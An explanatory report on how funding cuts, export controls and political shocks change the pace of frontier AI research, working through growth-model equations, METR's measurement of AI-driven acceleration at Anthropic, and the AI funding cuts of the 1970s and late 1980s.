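# How investment, regulation and political shocks change the pace of AI research

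## What sets the pace of AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build computer systems that do things people need intelligence for, such as writing software or proving theorems. Since about 2010 most of this work has used deep learning, which involves training a program, called a model, by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its output fits the examples it receives. A few companies, usually called labs, build the frontier models, which are the most capable ones at a given date. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. How quickly their models improve depends on computing power, money, skilled people and permission to build and sell. Events outside the research can suddenly disrupt any of these. For example, investors may lose confidence, a government may restrict chip sales, or a war may interrupt supplies. Economists call such events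 shocks.

### The inputs and who pays for them

Compute is the computing power that labs use to train, test and run models. Training compute goes into producing a finished model, and experiment compute goes into trial runs that search for better methods. Labs spend far more on research outside the final training run than on the run itself, although public discussion is mostly about training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion it spent on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, to generating artificial training data and to models that OpenAI never released. The figure was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Three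 companies are a small sample, and the percentages measure spending rather than computation. The split in computation is probably less lopsided, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, a lab that loses some of its chips could keep its next big training run on schedule by dropping trial runs, and outsiders might notice nothing for months.

Most of the money for compute is private. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The cloud companies buy the chips, and the labs pay them from sales and investors' money. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab use their parent companies' chips. Governments and universities once held a much larger share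 of AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that companies held 40% of the AI supercomputing power in its dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025, though the dataset covers only a tenth to a fifth of the world's capacity.

Researchers are the next input. Labs pay their salaries, but universities train most of them, and much of that training is publicly funded. Researchers produce algorithmic progress, which means better methods that get the same result from less compute. They need compute to test their ideas in experiments, so a lab needs both skilled researchers and enough chips.

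The data that models learn from, such as text and images, comes partly from the open internet and partly from models themselves. A lab that generates its own data pays for it through its spending on compute. A lab that is behind can also train on the answers of a more capable model (distillation), in which case the leading lab has in effect paid for the data. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model, Claude.

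The newest input is AI systems that do research, which also use labs' compute. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

### Four ways to measure the pace

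Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, estimate that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and efficiency twofold to sixfold. Effective compute would therefore grow between tenfold and thirtyfold a year, which is a wide range. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used growth in effective compute to define a tripling of the pace, but the organisers saw signs that some forecasters had understood the definition differently. Training compute alone can be a very misleading measure of the pace. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, put the company's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected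 $9 billion in 2025.

The other measures cover what models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. METR times paid professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

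One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, warned that people overestimate its precision. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. Unlike most real work, the tasks used to measure horizons come with full instructions and a clear test of success. They are also no longer hard enough to measure the strongest models reliably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

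Benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of test problems, are older and far more numerous. Bengio and colleagues describe the usual complaint that a high score may reflect memory because the model saw the problems during training. A benchmark also stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this second problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale and inferring each one's difficulty from overlapping results. Its units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon stood at 166 by October 2026, with two other models above it. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. If that rate still held, Argon's 16-point lead over GPT-5 would be a little over three doublings, but nobody can check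 this while the time horizon is beyond the range its tests can measure. The index does not correct for developers tuning their models to do well on tests.

A final measure is how many days followers trail leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked at open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and measured how long ago a closed model had first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when it was released a month earlier, and the gap grew only because time passed. The gap also varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it was about twice as long in cybersecurity. Raschka adds that labs may have reached the scores earlier with private models.

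A worse problem for studying shocks is that the gap is relative. If a shock slows the leader and the follower equally, the gap doesn't change. If it slows only the leader, the gap shrinks and the follower seems to have sped up.

### Two loops

More capable AI models bring in more revenue, revenue attracts investment, and investment buys the compute used to produce still more capable models. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every year since 2019. Companies could hardly have sustained that growth without investors who expected a return.

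Labs and cloud companies buy compute before the revenue exists, based on forecasts of what the next models will earn. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the revenue fails to come, companies may cut back sharply, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Research also competes with paying customers for chips, because the same machines serve both. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025.

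The second loop is political. Capable models frighten the public or interest the state, which leads to rules that slow or redirect research. Both loops affected Anthropic in autumn 2026. Chan and Huamani describe the company preparing to sell shares on the stock market while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

The effect of state interest is harder to predict than that of fear, since it can speed up one country's research and slow another's. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported in July that Chinese advances had left American AI policy facing a major choice. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. It recommended, among other things, building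 an American alternative and penalizing those who extract capabilities from American models. The success of Chinese labs thus became an argument for helping American labs and obstructing Chinese ones.

This loop is slower and looser than the first. The committee itself draws a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A congressional committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it for years because it was cheap and it worked. A lab whose revenue collapses has to react much sooner.

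### Three kinds of shock

When funding falls, labs cut compute first, especially compute they haven't bought yet, because they can cancel next year's chips more easily than they can replace a research team. Bengio and colleagues expect progress in that case to depend more on better methods. But finding better methods also takes a lot of compute, so they would make up for less of the loss than it might seem. According to a different Epoch AI article, labs with far less compute than their competitors find it harder to run experiments, train bigger models and serve many users. Serving fewer users cuts revenue, which carries the loss forward through the first loop. Such labs try to compensate by using their compute more efficiently.

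Tighter rules reduce researchers' access to the inputs they need, and what a rule covers determines which input is affected first. Export controls, which require a government licence before goods, services or technology go to foreigners, reduce access to compute when they cover chips. Privacy laws limit access to data. An order to withdraw a model stops its sales and also cuts off outside researchers who may have been using it for their own work.

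Political disruption, such as a change of government or a dispute over immigration, tends to affect researchers first. They lose grants or visas, or decide to leave. War is the exception, because it can first disrupt the energy, materials and transport that computing depends on.

### Level effects and growth effects

A shock can set a lab back once (a level effect) or change how fast it progresses (a growth effect). Suppose a lab's effective compute normally grows 10-fold a year, with a factor of 5 from more training compute and a factor of 2 from better methods. Lab A stops for six months, then resumes at the old rate. Lab B never stops, but its methods no longer improve, so its effective compute grows only 5-fold a year. The table compares each with an undisturbed lab.

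| Years since the shock began | Lab A: shortfall | Lab A: delay | Lab B: shortfall | Lab B: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 times | 6 months | 2 times | 3.6 months |
| 2 | 3.2 times | 6 months | 4 times | 7.2 months |
| 5 | 3.2 times | 6 months | 32 times | 18 months |

After one year, the complete stop looks more damaging. The two labs are equally far behind after about 20 months, and from then on B falls further behind every month while A stays exactly half a year late. An assessment made a year after a shock can therefore get the ranking backwards. The example assumes that later growth rates stay fixed, but those of real labs need not. A might catch up by copying others, or its lost revenue might slow it further.

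### The missing counterfactual

The undisturbed lab in that table is made up. In real cases, nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the shock. People have to estimate it, and their estimate often matters more than anything they measured.

The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without a shock is to extend the earlier trend, but the estimate depends on which trend is used. When METR (2026) revised its task suite in January, the doubling time of the time horizon over the whole period barely changed, from 195.8 days to 196.5. With the older suite, however, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 165.3 days. Over two years, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about 13 at the slower rate and about 21 at the faster one. If a lab's time horizon grew by a factor of 16 in the two years after a new regulation, the lab would be ahead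 of one counterfactual and behind the other.

METR faced the same difficulty in measuring a speed-up at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other labs' models. The METR team had access to internal data for 11 weeks. Outside readers can see less of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what the team found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

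Comparing affected countries or labs with ones that the shock did not affect removes the need to choose a trend. This works badly in AI because the two groups are connected. Followers learn from leaders' publications and train their models on the answers of leaders' models, so a rule that slows American labs may also slow Chinese ones. Chips that one country cannot buy may go to another.

The two loops also mean that shocks do not arrive at random, which seems the hardest problem to get around. Investors tend to withdraw when progress has disappointed them, so research that slows after a funding cut might have slowed anyway. Governments tend to act when progress is alarming, so research that stays fast after a new rule might have been even faster without it.

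## How a setback fades or grows: the growth models

The two labs in the table of shortfalls grew at fixed rates for five years. In practice, a lab's later progress depends on the compute it still has and the methods it has already found, so a setback can shrink or grow after its cause has gone. Economists have long used equations with this kind of dependence to explain how research drives economic growth, and AI forecasters have adapted them. Forecasters can use the equations to calculate how long a setback lasts, but the result depends on a few parameters that nobody has measured well.

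### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two equations. The first links what a model can do to what went into it:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of methods, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which comes from the economist Charles Jones, describes how methods improve:

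dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the experiments to double its rate of discovery. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of methods is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If β is 1, a lab whose methods have become twice as good makes further percentage gains half as fast with the same experiments.

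The main result takes three steps to derive. The symbols gA, gC, gE and gY stand for the growth rates of A, C, E and Y. These rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples every year has a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1.

1. More experiments speed up the growth of methods, and better methods slow it down. The two effects balance when β × gA equals λ × gE, so gA settles at (λ/β) × gE.
2. By the first equation, gY = γ × (gC + gA), where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
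3. If a lab splits its research compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate g. Then gY = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, provided γ is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is constant because the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen.

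This version leaves out researchers and treats compute as the only input to better methods. An appendix adds researchers, using an estimate that labour carries two-thirds of the weight at OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because compute is still used in both training and experiments. Investors who cut a lab's compute would probably also cut its hiring, which would bring the figure back towards 50%.

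### Two model families and a forecast

Testing whether γ is constant requires models that share their methods and differ only in compute. Whitfill and colleagues used two model families that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They plotted the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute. If γ is constant, this should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. They gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

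The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, so the ratio of data to model size, and therefore training efficiency, varied between sizes. Counting only the compute that an efficient training run would have needed for the same result raised the R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute multiplies the time horizon by a little under three.

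The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from 30 data points across two model families. Most of the time horizons were converted from other benchmarks, and the team measured the Llama ones less carefully than METR usually does. A bigger limitation for studying shocks is that the test holds methods fixed, so it supports the first equation but provides no evidence on the second, which determines how a lab recovers. The same data imply that methods improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

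Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, models would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach that point in 2033. At 80% reliability, the slowdown causes a seven-year delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a physical reason to expect something similar across the industry, which is that large computing projects take longer and longer to complete.

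The delays differ because the slowdown starts at a fixed date. It barely delays a milestone that a lab would have reached by 2028, but most of the work toward a later milestone falls in the slow period. This is the growth effect from the earlier example, measured in years until AI reaches a given ability. The forecast also depends on how much the line flattens at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues let the slope decline with scale, the fit improved again, to 0.972, and the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

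### When a temporary cut heals

Suppose a lab loses its experiment compute for six months, because of a legal order or a power shortage, and then gets back all the compute it would have had without the interruption. Its methods are then six months behind. From then on it runs the same experiments as an undisturbed lab, but it has easier ideas left to find, so it improves faster. The second equation implies that a small gap in log A shrinks at the rate β × gA, which equals λ × gE in the steady state.

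If λ is 0.5, half the gap closes in about 15 months when experiment compute triples every year, and in about 3.4 years when it grows 1.5-fold a year. The table gives the exact delay, in months, for the six-month example.

| Years since experiments resumed | Delay if compute triples yearly | Delay if compute grows 1.5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
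| 5 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

Fast growth in compute helps a lab recover from an interruption because it makes old experiments unimportant. A lab that triples its compute every year soon runs more experiments in a month than it missed during the whole interruption. A second shock that slows compute growth would therefore prolong the effects of an earlier interruption, even if the two were unrelated.

Whitfill and colleagues say the half-life of such adjustments is "on the order of months" and therefore ignore them. With compute tripling yearly, a half-life that short requires a fairly high λ. It is under eight months at λ = 1, but 19 months at λ = 0.4, which some forecasters assume. The difference matters little in a forecast to 2035, but one year after a shock, most of the damage would remain at λ = 0.4 but not at λ = 1.

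Everything so far assumes that compute returns to its old path, but often it doesn't. If a lab's compute also stops growing for six months and then resumes its normal growth rate from the same level, the lab stays six months behind schedule permanently, like Lab A earlier. A deliberate halt during which unused chips pile up (an overhang) is closer to the case where the delay fades.

A permanent loss of chips lies somewhere between these. If a lab loses 90% of its compute and the remainder triples yearly as before, its methods fall further and further behind until the lag approaches 2.1 years, the time compute takes to grow tenfold. This is a level effect, but because it takes years to arrive in full, an observer in the first year could easily mistake it for a growth effect.

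### When AI does the research

Better models now help to find better methods, and an extra factor, A^φ, can add this effect to the equation. The growth rate of methods is then proportional to E^λ × A^(φ−β). A higher A still makes ideas harder to find, but it also means better models to help with the research, and this second effect is stronger if φ is larger than β.

If β is 0.6 and φ is 0.3, a lab whose methods are 20% worse than those of a rival with equal experiment compute improves about 7% faster than the rival, and the gap closes. If φ is 0.9 instead, the lab improves about 6% more slowly and the gap widens. When φ is above β, progress also accelerates even with constant compute, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues assume that one does not occur, and say their forecast applies only until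 one begins.

The delay can shorten even while the gap in capability widens. In this equation the quality of methods depends only on the total of all past experiments, with each moment's compute counted as E^λ. An interruption subtracts a fixed amount from that total. As long as experiment compute keeps growing, the lab needs less and less time to make up the missing amount, whatever φ is. With φ above β, a lab could go from six months behind to two months behind yet have a larger capability gap than before, since two months of explosive progress may exceed six months of ordinary progress. This assumes that the lab keeps its compute. If it lost customers because its models were worse, the revenue loop would reduce its compute, and the delay could lengthen.

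Estimates of φ and β are mostly educated guesses. A research note from February 2026, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, has eight parameters, including a β between 0.3 and 1. In its model, AI gradually takes over research tasks, and people concentrate on those that remain. The note gives no φ, but its ranges for the weight of labour and the speed of automation imply a value between about 0.02 and 0.23 at high levels of automation, which is below the lowest β. Gaps left by setbacks would therefore close throughout the note's range. This is partly because the note makes deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates research completely. Even so, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035 in most simulations, so extremely fast progress doesn't require φ to exceed β.

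The note simplifies a much larger model with 33 parameters, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That model has three stages:

- In the first, AI takes over coding, which lets a lab implement experiments faster.
- In the second, AI catches up with the best people in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
- In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself.

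Additional coding help matters less and less as the lab runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep progress accelerating without more chips. That depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find, which is another form of the comparison between φ and β. Simulated outcomes range from a takeoff of a few months to an acceleration that fades until more compute arrives. AI Futures Project says that only some of the parameter values are grounded in data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

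*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, from the research organisation Forethought, focuses on the same contest. In the paper, AI systems that can do AI research first speed up progress in methods by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Whether progress then accelerates or gradually slows depends on the returns to further research.

One objection from economics is that φ can't stay high forever, because AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, however many of them a lab has. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the argument with a standard formula in which labour and compute can replace each other only to a limited extent. With one plausible value for that limit, an infinite supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress in methods by at most about thirtyfold. Near such a ceiling, extra AI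 labour adds almost nothing, φ falls towards zero, and gaps start to close again. But a lab that lost its chips at the wrong moment could still fall very far behind before reaching a ceiling that high.

### A tenfold cut in compute

The first equation works well when compute grows smoothly, but badly when a lab suddenly loses most of it. If C is the size of the latest training run, the equation overstates the slowdown, because a tenfold cut in compute lowers the lab's capability at once even though the lab still has its best model. If C is all the training compute the lab has ever used, the equation understates the slowdown, because the cut hardly changes C and every new method improves the whole stock, including training runs that ended years ago.

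A better approach applies new methods only to compute that the lab spends from now on. Let Q be the effective compute in the lab's best model and T the training compute it spends per year. Then:

dQ/dt = T × A

The pace of progress is the growth rate of Q, which is T × A / Q. When the lab loses nine-tenths of its compute, T and the pace both fall tenfold. But A now grows faster than Q, so the pace recovers until Q and A grow at the same rate. The lasting effect depends on how much slower that rate is than it would have been with all the compute.

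To find out, we can compare two labs at the moment each reaches the same Q. One lab's compute is frozen at the original level, and the other's at a level k times lower. N is the factor by which the second lab is slower, and m is the factor by which the cut reduces its research effort.

1. Each lab's pace equals the growth rate of its methods, which is proportional to research effort divided by A^β. So N equals m multiplied by (A of the cut lab / A of the full lab)^β.
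2. The pace also equals T × A / Q in both labs. With k times less T, the same Q and a pace N times slower, the cut lab must have methods k/N times better. It took longer to get to this Q, and found more ideas on the way.
3. Putting this into the first step gives N = m × (k/N)^β, and solving for N gives:

N = (m × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

With k = 10, m = 2.5 and β = 1, N is the square root of 25, so progress is five times slower. If ideas hardly get harder to find (β near zero), the slowdown equals m, the loss of research effort. If they get harder extremely fast, the slowdown is the full factor of ten, because better methods can't offset any of it.

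Simulations with a modified version of the AI Futures Model put the slowdown from a tenfold cut at about sixfold, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Modest changes in the two uncertain quantities are enough to produce nearly all of that range:

| How fast ideas get harder (β) | Slowdown if research effort falls 2.5-fold | Slowdown if research effort falls 5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
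| 1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The 2.5 figure comes from interviews and surveys in which AI researchers estimated how much they would lose with less compute. Few of them can have experienced a tenfold cut. METR's research note gives compute more weight, and its ranges imply a fall in research effort of 3.3-fold to 7.6-fold.

The sixfold slowdown compares two labs whose compute is frozen. It would be larger relative to a lab whose compute kept growing. The calculation also treats progress as one continuous training run. A lab that had to start a new model from scratch would have to rebuild Q with a tenth of the compute, so a real cut would probably cause a longer delay than the formula predicts.

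The effect of a shock also depends on when it happens. In one run of the AI Futures Model, compute stops growing at the start of 2027, and the full automation of coding arrives in 2039 instead of 2030. If growth stops two years later, the delay is only about a year, because the lab already has most of the compute it needs and the shortfall builds up gradually. These results come from a single set of parameters, but the reason for the difference is general. A limit on growth barely delays a lab that is about to reach a milestone, while a cut to existing compute slows it immediately.

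### The models against the data of 2025 and 2026

Growth in the time horizon has sped up. If the horizon grows in proportion to compute, that should happen only when growth in compute speeds up too. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put the doubling time for models released in 2025 at about 3.5 months, half the original seven months. Figures in the newsletter Understanding AI show a similar acceleration. The time horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, doubling about every five months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours only six months later, a doubling every three months.

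For the simple model to explain this, compute would have to grow at twice its former logarithmic rate, for example 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. That seems very unlikely. But a faster-growing time horizon doesn't necessarily mean faster research. The AI Futures Project points out that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the curve should eventually bend upwards even if research continues at the same pace. According to the note from METR, changing only the parameter for this bend can move the AI Futures Model's date for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

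Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration, though not everywhere. The three metrics that showed it were all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, because a computer can check the answers automatically. Labs have also targeted these fields deliberately. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

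The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it. People who see only public models would have seen a smaller speed-up.

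METR is cautious about the number, which covers well-specified tasks, and the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The team also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

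Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up in overall progress requires a much larger one in research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better methods. If only methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Methods depend on labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as progress speeds up, so by late 2026 the necessary increase may be around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. This agreement gives the estimate some support, but people's impressions of their own speed are weak evidence, and the calculation depends on weighting labour and experiments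 equally.

Experiment compute may explain more of this than METR's 80% suggests. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models progress in methods as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

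This disagreement matters for predicting the effect of a shock. If AI labour drives the acceleration by itself, a lab that loses chips for its experiments keeps much of its speed. If the acceleration also needs a matching supply of compute, chip controls and funding cuts slow research more than before, because they also limit what the AI researchers can achieve. Tadepalli's argument seems more convincing here, since AI researchers run on the lab's compute and also need it to test their ideas.

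The finding doesn't settle whether φ exceeds β. If φ is below β, the growth rate of methods eventually settles at λ × gE / (β − φ), so AI help raises the rate without making it rise forever. A φ of 60% to 67% of β would be enough to make methods improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. A φ above β would look much the same in the first year. After that, as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate, the acceleration should level off if φ is below β and continue if φ is above it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

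## The funding cuts of the 1970s and late 1980s

The growth models predict how much of a setback remains after years or decades, so old shocks test them best. AI research lost funding in the 1970s and again from 1987, and people often call both periods AI winters. The second was clearly severe, but it is harder to say whether the 1970s had a winter at all.

### Translation, robots and defence money

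American agencies began to support machine translation heavily in 1954, mainly because they wanted to read Russian documents. Ten years later the government asked seven scientists, led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to review the results. Their Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The agencies had spent about $20 million by then, and the funding soon dried up. The committee still recommended basic research on language and tools to help human translators.

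In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI in 1972 and published his report in 1973. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but he rejected the attempt to combine them in a general science of machine intelligence, which included most work on robots. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must search grows so quickly with the size of a problem that a method that solves a toy example can be useless on a real one.

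The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council also wanted grounds to stop funding Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Most British universities lost government support for AI. Research continued at a few, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex, but large-scale funding returned only in 1983, with the £350 million Alvey computing programme.

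Most American funding for AI research came from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which became DARPA in 1972. In the 1960s it gave large sums to MIT, Stanford and a few other centres and asked for little in return. In November 1969, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to research with a "direct and apparent" military use. Congress repealed it a year later, but according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, enforced them strictly and wanted milestones and a measure of success for every project. At the start of the 1970s, DARPA's computing office had spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applications. Heilmeier roughly reversed those shares and kept the total flat.

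The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that DARPA's AI funding for the leading laboratories, at Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford, did not "even diminish much", although the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results. Robotics did worse, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where Shakey, an early mobile robot, was built. SRI researcher Peter Hart moved into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. As Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Hart then ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and in 1983 helped found his own company.

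### A growing field

Haigh's evidence against an AI winter in the 1970s is the growth in membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and about 23% a year after it. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so the general growth of computing doesn't explain the increase.

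Joining an interest group takes little commitment, and membership doesn't measure how much research people did or how good it was. But these numbers are hard to reconcile with a field in collapse. Haigh suggests that any slowdown hit hardest at the few laboratories with big DARPA contracts, and that their researchers later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

The top American laboratories had some reason to complain, because DARPA's total funding, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and had not recovered by 1979, so a flat computing budget bought less each year. The cuts of the 1970s seem to have changed what these laboratories worked on and tightened their budgets somewhat, while the number of people interested in AI kept rising, but the loss was more serious in Britain.

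### The boom of the 1980s and its collapse

Expert systems helped revive AI funding. The computer maker DEC used one, called XCON, to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Japan announced a Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, with a budget of about $850 million, and American researchers warned that Japan would overtake the United States. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year programme costing about $1 billion. Its goals included an autonomous vehicle for the Army and a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots. Federal spending on AI research, including this programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

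The commercial side failed first. Several companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. By 1987 ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could run Lisp more cheaply, and the market for the specialized machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed within roughly a year. Expert systems declined more slowly. Customers had bought them to reduce their need for scarce experts, but maintaining the rules required other scarce experts. Haigh notes that DEC had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989, which few companies could afford. The industry shrank but survived, and a review cited by the National Research Council in 1999 estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use.

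Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, cut government funding for AI after he took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He thought that computers were too slow for AI and that the field lacked basic ideas, which no crash programme could supply. Roland and Shiman report that the office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989, a cut of over a third. DARPA abandoned the autonomous vehicle and moved money into parallel computers, which do many calculations at once. Speech recognition and Navlab, a self-driving vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon, gained funding.

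The effect on basic research across the whole government was smaller, at least at first. The National Research Council's figures, in millions of dollars, run to 1988:

| Year | DARPA | Other defence | Civilian agencies | Total basic AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 44.1 |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 63.1 |
| 1986 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 23.5 | 81.5 |
| 1987 | 44.0 | 15.0 | 26.5 | 85.5 |
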